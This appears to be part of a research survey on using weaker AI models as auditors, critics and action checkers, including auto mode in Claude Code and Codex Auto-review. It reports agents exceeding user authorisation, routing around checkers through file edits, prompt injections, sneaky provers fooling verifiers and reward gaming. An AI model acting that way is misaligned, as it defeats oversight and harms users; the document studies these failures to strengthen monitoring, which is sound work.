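Jin and colleagues compared two ways of using a strong model: having it revise its answer after a weak model's critique, and having it make repeated attempts. They gave both methods the same number of final answers, but each critique-and-revision run calls the strong model twice, once to answer and once to revise. Their results can also be compared at the same number of strong-model calls, which is closer to equal compute. The table shows how often at least one final answer was right. The third task is competition mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B as the critic and Qwen3-8B as the strong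 model.

| Strong-model calls | Science: attempts / critiques | Instructions: attempts / critiques | Mathematics: attempts / critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% / 52% | 68% / 72% | 82% / 75% |
| 4 | 75% / 67% | 72% / 80% | 82% / 82% |
| 8 | 81% / 77% | 76% / 85% | 83% / 82% |
| 16 | 84% / 86% | 78% / 88% | 87% / 85% |

Weak critiques work clearly better than repeated attempts on following instructions. On science they do worse at every budget except the largest, and on mathematics they never do better. The measure favours repeated attempts because they produce twice as many final answers and only one has to be right. Repeated attempts would help less if the user could not tell which answer was right. Olausson and colleagues likewise found that repairing programs often had only a modest advantage over writing new ones, and sometimes none, once they counted the computation used for repairs.

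In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), an agent made a second attempt with or without a critic's advice. Both had the same writing budget, and the attempts with advice improved more at every stage of training. The experiment compared only these two conditions, so it does not show whether a different auditor would have helped enough to justify the resources it used.

Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the SWE-bench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as its critic, up from 8.8%, but the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28. A small trained critic saved more than it cost when paired with another worker, GPT-OSS-20B. The agent finished in fewer steps, which reduced the cost from $0.07 to $0.03, including the critic's own cost.

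The missing comparison depends heavily on prices. In the earlier example of a worker that gets 5% of 1,000 answers wrong, the auditor raised 135 flags. If the repairer fixes 60% of the wrong answers it receives and breaks 10% of the right ones, the net gain is about 14 right answers. Suppose each attempt by the strong model costs 1 unit and each answer the small auditor reads costs 0.05 units. Auditing all 1,000 answers costs 50 units and repairing the 135 flagged ones costs 135, for a total of 185.

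The same 185 units would be enough for second attempts at 185 randomly chosen answers, about 9 of which would be wrong. If 60% of the second attempts at those 9 succeeded, and the better of the two answers were always chosen, 5 or 6 more answers would be correct.

Suppose a strong auditor catches 90% of the errors and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. If each reading uses half as many units as an attempt, 185 units cover only a third of the answers and the gain is about 8. If a reading uses a tenth as many units as an attempt, the strong auditor can read every answer within the budget and the gain is 25. The strong auditor beats the small one whenever a reading uses less than about a quarter of the units an attempt does.

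The small auditor's recall matters even more than the price. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B caught only 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors. At that recall and the same false-alarm rate, the auditor in this example would lead to about 5 successful repairs and 9 or 10 harmful ones, so it would be better not to spend the money.

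## Experiments on what else changes an auditor's verdict

Even with the same model, an auditor's recall and false-alarm rate depend on what else the model has read, how closely its errors match the worker's, and whether the worker was trained to pass its audits.

### An earlier repair in the auditor's context

A language model's context is all the text it takes as input when it replies. If a pipeline runs as one long conversation, the context of each audit may include earlier audits and the repairs that followed. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether this history changes the next verdict.

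The auditors were Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B, open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which answered without extended reasoning. They read 465 ProcessBench solutions in which human annotators had marked every step correct, so any error they flagged was a false alarm. In some audits, the context already contained a finished exchange in which the model had audited a solution to a different problem and then responded to a request to repair it. The request to audit the new solution was the same, character for character, with and without this exchange. Each model judged each solution eight times, and the researchers repeated the test with five wordings of the instructions.

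Any extra text might change a verdict, so the researchers also tried an exchange of the same length about a task other than auditing. Compared with this control, the earlier audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The control changed the rate by less than 2 points with the main wording.

To find out why, the researchers ran the same audits on 929 solutions with known errors. The table compares audits with no earlier exchange to audits that followed a repair, both using the main wording. The values of *d′* (discrimination) and *c* (threshold) come from the published rates.

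| Auditor | False alarms | Errors caught | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.22 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The auditors flagged fewer right solutions and slightly fewer wrong ones, as they would if they had only become more reluctant to flag. Their threshold, *c*, rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of those rises were still significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. No change in *d′*, which measures how well they tell right from wrong, was significant after the correction. But *d′* rose slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the smallest change the experiment could detect was twice as large for *d′* as for *c*. So the auditors may also have become a little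 better at telling right from wrong.

The higher threshold helped because these auditors had been flagging too much. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 of them plainly wrong. In one, the model confirmed that 5 trees producing 6 lemons each a year give 300 lemons in 10 years, but still flagged how the worker had handled the units. Of the other nine alarms, eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one probably exposed a mistake by the annotators. The average of recall and the share of correct solutions that the auditor passed rose in all 15 combinations, although only six of the increases remained significant after the correction.

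That average gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, which may not suit a particular pipeline. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's recall fell by 1.6 points, while its false-alarm rate fell by 3.5 points. If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, this change does more harm than good only when more than about two-thirds of the solutions are wrong. If a missed error is ten times as bad, that threshold drops to about 18%.

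When the two Qwen models reasoned before answering, their false-alarm rates fell to about 6%. The earlier repair still lowered the rates by 1.1 to 1.3 points compared with the control, but the average no longer rose.

Nobody has fully explained the effect, and no single part of the earlier exchange accounted for it in all three models. Ministral's false alarms fell by a further 4 to 6 points, at every wording, when that exchange concerned a solution with a real error. The two Qwen models did not reliably show this further drop. Ministral's result contradicts what earlier research would predict. That research found that models' judgements drift towards the tone of the preceding conversation, which implies more flags after an audit that found an error.

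Mazaheri and Mazaheri also told the auditors about later repairs. Whether the same model or another would do the repair made no detectable difference. Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was about 3 percentage points higher when it expected to make a repair only if it reported an error than when it expected to make one regardless. A model trying to avoid work would have raised fewer false alarms when the repair depended on its report.

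The main effect does not go in the same direction for every model. Before the experiment, the researchers had excluded two Gemma models whose false-alarm rates barely responded to instructions to be lenient or strict. On one of them, an earlier repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. Anyone who runs audits in one continuing conversation would therefore need to measure the auditor's error rates in that setting, because they may differ from those in a fresh conversation.

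### Work that the auditor appears to have written

A model may also judge work more leniently if the conversation implies that it wrote the work itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models, several of them small, in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote changes to programs and rated how likely each was to be correct. When the change appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation, GPT-5 rated a working change above a faulty one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when it rated the change in its next reply after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in the same reply.

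Unlike Mazaheri and Mazaheri's auditors, GPT-5 became worse at telling correct changes from faulty ones, because its ratings rose mainly for the faulty ones. In another setting, a model became five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after reading malicious instructions hidden in the project's files. More reasoning did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared mostly when the model really had written the code and the code was in its own earlier turn. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's changes equally well in every format, so a developer who tested a monitor only on stored examples from other models could miss the problem. In scenarios about phishing emails and similar risks, however, models showed some leniency towards other authors' actions.

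Moving the work to a fresh conversation largely avoids the bias. Developers may be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the worker's own conversation instead, because that is simpler and can reuse computation. A separate small auditor usually starts with a fresh context anyway, an advantage over self-review that doesn't depend on its size.

### Suggestions that the auditor repeats

A fresh context may still contain another model's opinion of the work. Suppose the worker adds a note to the coat solution saying that any mistake is probably in the tax calculation. An auditor might then look for a mistake in step 5 and overlook step 3.

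*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured this kind of influence. The experiment simulated a product's route through six companies, from certifying the raw materials to delivering the product to a shop. At each company, an AI agent did one step and filed a report. In half of the runs, one of the first five steps introduced a fault, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. The auditor read the six reports and the initial paperwork and had to name the step where the fault began.

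An agent that noticed a problem reported its type, described it and named the step it suspected. Arslan then deleted only the suspected step from the reports and ran the audits again. The auditor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the agents were either GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often the auditor named the right step, and how often it did so from the full paperwork without any reports.

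| Agents | Was the right step among their suggestions? | With suggestions | Without | Full paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

Wrong suggestions made the auditor less accurate than a random choice among five steps, which would be right 20% of the time. When GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions were all wrong, the auditor chose one of them 94% of the time. After the deletion, it chose one of those steps only 3% of the time.

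In runs without a fault, the auditor also mostly relayed the agents' conclusions. It accused nobody in 7,996 runs where every agent had stayed silent. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Deleting the suggestions also removes useful information when they are right. Based on the gains and losses in the table, deletion should raise the auditor's overall accuracy if the suggestions are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions were wrong in about 60% of these runs, and deleting them raised overall accuracy from 26.0% to 35.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5's were wrong in 27%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

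Wrong suggestions from GPT-4.1 mini also misled stronger auditors. GPT-5 named the right step 5% of the time with them and 28% without them, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14% of the time with them and 53% without them. In a second simulation, about software delivery, deleting wrong suggestions raised Qwen's accuracy by 48 and 61 points, and deleting right ones did not clearly lower it. Both simulations are artificial, and the deletion test followed up a study whose original hypothesis, about shared responsibility, had failed. However, Arslan fixed the plans for the stronger auditors and the second simulation in advance.

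Arslan suggests putting a report's observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a designer can withhold the conclusions from the auditor. The repairer could still receive them. Anthropic similarly hides the worker's explanations from the model that checks Claude Code's actions.

### Errors that the worker and auditor share

Hiding the worker's conclusion does not help if the auditor reaches the same wrong conclusion by itself. The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of this risk, because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them.

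Error consistency corrects for this by measuring the models' agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. If the two models match on 91% of questions and would match on 82% by chance, their error consistency is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they match no more often than chance. But this measure counts two different wrong answers as a match, even though an auditor that reaches a different wrong answer would still reject the worker's.

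In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. With four options, models that chose at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. Across 71 models, the average was 60%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the overlap, but an auditor that shares the wrong answer misses the error whatever the cause.

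The judge in the earlier example solves 70% of four-option questions and flags any answer that differs from its own. Its recall is 90% only if its errors are independent of the worker's. If it chooses the worker's wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, recall falls to 82%. If it also fails on 60% of the questions the worker gets wrong, because the same questions are hard for both, recall falls to 64%.

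Adding more auditors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong at the same time on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than 0.1%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5.

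A majority vote also doesn't reliably recover knowledge that only some of the models have. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%.

### Choosing an auditor from another family

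A common remedy is to use an auditor from a different family of models, usually from another developer. The best evidence for this comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. For each pairing of solver and checker, it measured how much the share of right answers would rise if the user kept only the answers the checker accepted.

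The gain was largest when the checker came from a different family and smallest when a model checked itself. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Training in reasoning made the Qwen models less useful for checking their own work but more useful for checking other families' work. One reason may be that reasoning models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions. Models from different families also differ in ability, so family may not account for the whole difference in gains.

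A judge can overrate another model's work because the two models are similar. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

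Other results suggest that changing the family may achieve little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) varied the auditor's size and family separately in a system that checked 300 public claims. Some models proposed quotations as evidence, and the auditor judged what each quotation showed without seeing what its proposer said it proved. When the system reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time, whichever auditor it used. Using a larger auditor or one from another family did not make the system's verdicts more independent of those of a single model that judged the same evidence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models made similar errors when estimating quantities, and that these errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the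 same family.

Models' accuracy may affect how often they make the same mistakes more than sharing a developer does. In Kim and colleagues' four-option data, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 points. Their statistical model implies that two models from different developers would agree on about 74% of the questions both get wrong if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but on about 58% if one of them were instead a standard deviation less accurate than average. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and Hossain and colleagues found the strongest overlap among accurate judges, including those from different providers.

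A weak auditor may therefore share fewer of a strong worker's particular mistakes than another strong model would. But it also makes more mistakes of its own, and in Goel and colleagues' study, small judges were more biased towards models similar to themselves. An operator can use a sample of checked work to measure directly how many of the actual worker's errors the auditor catches, which is what matters for a pipeline.

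Giving an auditor different information than the worker had can also make it more independent. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that even an auditor running on the same model as the worker can catch errors by comparing several attempts, looking up one disputed fact or concentrating on a single claim.

### Rewarding a worker for passing the audit

The auditor's verdict can also serve as a reward in the worker's training. The worker then learns to do more of whatever the auditor accepts, and a wrong solution that the auditor accepts gets the same reward as a correct one.

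Suppose an auditor catches 90% of a worker's errors but usually accepts a proof that cites an impressive theorem in place of a missing step. During training, such proofs are rewarded and become more common, while the errors that the auditor catches become rarer. The auditor's recall on the remaining errors falls, although the auditor has not changed. Its approval rate may rise throughout, which could make the training look successful.

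Researchers have often seen the measured score and the true quality diverge when they train a model long enough on an imperfect measure of quality. The risk is greatest when the measure comes from a model weaker than the one in training, because the stronger model may find faults that the weaker one cannot recognise. The small code repairer that Fu and colleagues rewarded only for passing a validator was a mild case of this.

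### Prover-verifier games

One proposed remedy is to train the auditor against attempts to fool it. In a prover-verifier game, the prover is the worker and the verifier is a weaker model that estimates whether a solution is right. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats.

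Ideally, the verifier accepts every right solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution, whoever writes it. The helpful prover should also learn to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tested a version of this on school mathematics, but their prover reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained just to be right, a loss they called a legibility tax.

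Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss by separating solving from explaining. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer unusually convincing. A sneaky version of the translator receives the right answer and tries to make a different one convincing.

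The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so separating the solver from the translator avoided almost all of the loss. Kim and Lee note that the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof, which may explain part of that game's low score.

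The sneaky translator is also direct evidence that training can lead a model to wrong solutions that convince a small verifier. It succeeded in both rounds but needed more training in the second, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. An ordinary worker is not trained to be wrong, so the experiment does not show how quickly one would begin to produce such solutions.

The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but the accuracy figures do not show that they are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people. In a preliminary trial with an even smaller verifier, of 0.5 billion parameters, they saw little improvement in clarity. The translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, so 43% of its explanations still end in a wrong answer. The verifier was trained only on the tricks that the sneaky translator found.

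## What deployed code reviewers and action checkers show

Most of the auditors described so far read work that researchers had collected for a test, but several companies now also run auditors on everyday work. Some are code reviewers, which comment on a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code, and others are action checkers, which decide whether an agent may carry out a command. In everyday use nobody knows beforehand which outputs are wrong, so much of the evidence is indirect, such as how often people act on an auditor's comments.

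### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's reviewer reads every change the company's engineers propose. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It runs on the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes much of the code, so it is not a weak auditor in most senses. The worker is either Codex or a person. The repairer is the author of the change, often with help from Codex.

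Most earlier reviewers received only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't detect, for example, that another file still uses a function the change has renamed. Trębacz and colleagues had people grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. As described earlier, with access to the whole project it found more of these problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review also made its comments less likely to be wrong or trivial.

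In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade its comments struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz had more than once rejected a comment on familiar code, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right.

OpenAI tuned the reviewer to favour precision over recall. When it comments, authors change the code in response 52.7% of the time. The rate is 53% for code that people wrote and 46% for code that Codex wrote on its own.

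These percentages can differ from the reviewer's precision, since an author may ignore a correct comment about a minor fault, or let Codex make an unnecessary edit because that is quicker than arguing. They also don't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed changes contain a serious fault, and authors act on every correct comment and no others. If the reviewer flags 80 of the faulty changes and 70 sound ones, authors act on 53% of its comments. If it flags 40 faulty changes and 35 sound ones, they still act on 53%, but it misses 60 faulty changes instead of 20.

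Trębacz and colleagues compare the rates for Codex's code and people's code partly to check whether Codex is learning to write code with faults the reviewer misses. They find the rates similar enough to be reassuring. But a fault the reviewer misses produces no comment, so it doesn't lower either percentage. They also observe that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes. This is more relevant, but they give no numbers, and better-written code could have the same effect.

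OpenAI also tested how much the reviewer has to write to find a fault. The test used problems that an earlier reviewing model had reported and people had confirmed. GPT-5.1-Codex reviewed the same code with different limits on its tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It found a large share of the known serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens that the worker had used to write the code. Raising the limit mostly improved its confidence estimates and reduced false alarms. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known faults in code that Codex had written, and that share fell faster than it did for other code as the limit was lowered.

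The test is good evidence that checking can take much less compute than writing. It probably overstates recall, because a similar model had already found every fault in it. It also can't show whether any new faults the reviewer reports when given more tokens are real. Results were weaker on Codex's code, so a small token budget may be too small for reviewing a strong worker's output. Codex's faults may be less obvious than people's, or the reviewer may miss the same kinds of faults that Codex does.

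### Cloudflare's cheap reviewers and expensive coordinator

Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, first tried giving one model the changed lines and asking it to find bugs. The model produced a flood of vague suggestions, such as advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the replacement, which uses up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinator. The models differ in cost according to the job:

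| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Coordinating | Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 |
| Reviewing code quality, security and performance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex |
| Reviewing documentation, release files and instructions for coding agents | Kimi K2.5 |

The reviewers search the code for problems in their own area and label each one critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator merges duplicates, discards findings that look speculative or wrong, and checks uncertain ones against the source code. It then decides whether to approve the change. The coordinator, which is the most expensive model, therefore judges the cheaper models' flags, like the second auditor in the two-stage arithmetic earlier. This can remove false alarms, but a fault that no reviewer reports will usually get through.

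Cloudflare's engineers found that the most useful instructions for their code reviewers were about what not to report. For example, the security reviewer's prompt excludes theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. With these prompts, the system averages only about 1.2 findings per review.

The size of a change determines how many models read it. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, at an average cost of $0.20. A large change gets all the specialists and costs $1.68 on average. Any change to security-related files gets the same review as a large change, because a single line can do a lot of damage.

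In its first month the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes, and half of the reviews took less than four minutes. Engineers used an emergency override on 0.6% of the changes, the figure Cloudflare is proudest of. This rate is a poor measure of false alarms because the system leans towards approval, so most changes need no override, and engineers can dismiss findings they disagree with by replying "won't fix".

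Cloudflare calls the system's accuracy impressive but gives neither precision nor recall. The reviewers assign the severity labels themselves, and nobody has published how many of the critical findings were real. Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer labelled the highest share of its findings critical, at 4%, but Cloudflare's own counts put the code-quality reviewer's share at 8.6%. Cloudflare also does not say how much of the code came from models, so the results do not show how well cheap reviewers check a strong model's work.

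Cloudflare says its reviewers struggle with faults such as a design that takes the system in the wrong direction, an interface change that breaks another team's software, and errors that appear only when two processes run in a particular order. Detecting these faults mostly requires information from outside the code change.

### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode, the Claude Code setting that replaces most requests for the user's permission, has a checker with a much narrower job. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

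1. Claude Code carries out actions that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, without consulting the checker.
2. For other actions, it gives the checker the user's messages and the worker's actions. It removes the worker's explanations and the results of its commands.
3. The checker replies with a single token, "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
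4. If the reply is "yes", the same model reads the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If it still objects, Claude Code blocks the action and tells the worker to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it asks the user.

The same model does both steps, so the fast filter is weaker only because it is allowed less reasoning. Only the last instruction changes between the steps, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

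Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. It measured misses on simulated data leaks and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the worker went beyond what the user had authorised. In one example, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the worker tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
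|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter flags 850 and the reasoning step clears all but 40 of those. The reasoning step also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. On the overeager cases, *d′*, calculated with the formulas given earlier, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so reasoning improves discrimination as well as raising the threshold. But the 17% miss rate is based on nine misses in 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

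In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the worker to "clean up the PR" wants a proposed change tidied and has not authorised a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but no version it tried improved the checker's performance overall.

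Hiding the worker's explanations also has a drawback. If the worker deletes job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the checker cannot tell whether the worker looked it up or made it up. Anthropic nevertheless found that the checker did worse on the overeager cases when it could read the worker's messages and the results of its commands. The company thinks the shorter record is easier to read and gives the worker less chance to influence the verdict. The checker missed the fewest cases when the user's messages were removed as well, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

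Anthropic has changed the system since it published these rates. The checker was Claude Sonnet 4.6 then, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Sonnet 5 often checks more capable workers from the Opus and Fable lines. The consent rules are also stricter. Writing "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block unless the message also names the branch.

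The worker now gets less information about each block than it did at first, when it received a reason. By September 2026, Anthropic's documentation gave the usual message as the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". The message is now usually the name of the rule the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". Anthropic has not published how these changes affected the worker's ability to find an alternative.

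### Auto mode compared with human approvers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid testers mentioned earlier. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both, rather than from auto mode alone, would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

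The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People may therefore be better at auditing a few important decisions than a stream of small ones.

The planted commands were easier than many real cases, because nobody could mistake them for something the user had asked for. The study also compared only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so it does not show how many harmless ones each would have refused.

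Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

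Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tested the checker by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the project, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

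### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the extent of the action or its risk vague. In auto mode, Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the checks failed to stop 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

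A summary of the study, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the counts behind this figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the worker, and Claude Opus judged which actions the user had authorised, with people verifying its judgements. Combining these counts with the published rates gives the following breakdown:

| | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
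| Checker blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Checker allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Never reached the checker | 51 | 42 |

Even a perfect checker would have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions, because they were edits to files inside the project and never reached it. Anthropic exempts such edits because users can inspect and undo them later. That works for ordinary source code, but when the worker could not find the command it expected to use, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. Such an edit could have the same effect as a command that the checker would have examined.

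The checker also did badly on the actions it examined. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so its verdicts did not indicate whether the user had agreed. It seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object, compared with 77.6% when it concerned the widest group. False alarms rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones. This fits Anthropic's own finding that the checker detects danger better than consent.

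Ji and colleagues do not think their figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had noticed each overreach. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests whose authorised and unauthorised targets were close together, and counted the edits that skip the checker. An operator whose users give vague instructions should expect a miss rate above 17%, but neither study shows how far above.

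Edits inside the project are still exempt, except those to some protected files, but the current checker looks for certain dangerous edits later, when the worker tries to commit or push them to the shared code. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, kept the exemption when it ran auto mode with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the checker.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

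OpenAI released a similar checker, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that prevents it from using the network or changing files elsewhere on the computer. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it asks for permission, and Auto-review, a separate agent, decides whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

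The checker was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. It refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, including unintended data transfers and irreversible deletions. OpenAI says more powerful models were better in its tests at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. Using a cheaper checker therefore loses some accuracy, but OpenAI does not say how much. The 90.3% is not comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real overeager actions, because each company used its own cases.

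OpenAI estimated Auto-review's false alarm rate by running it on requests that OpenAI employees had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This estimate assumes that the employees were right to approve every request. If they approve requests as readily as Claude Code users do, Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals, so a false alarm disrupts work much less than one that ends the job. The alternative may not be safer, though. When a command was unavailable, the workers in Ji and colleagues' test also found other routes, some of which avoided the checker. OpenAI monitors for attempts to get around Auto-review and stops a run after repeated refusals. It also warns that testers misled the checker into approving commands, and that a worker with hidden intentions could do harm inside the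 sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to make ten attempts with each of 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.0% of the attempts succeeded without any approval step and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Claude models without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode helps. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.8% figure may be out of date.

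### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

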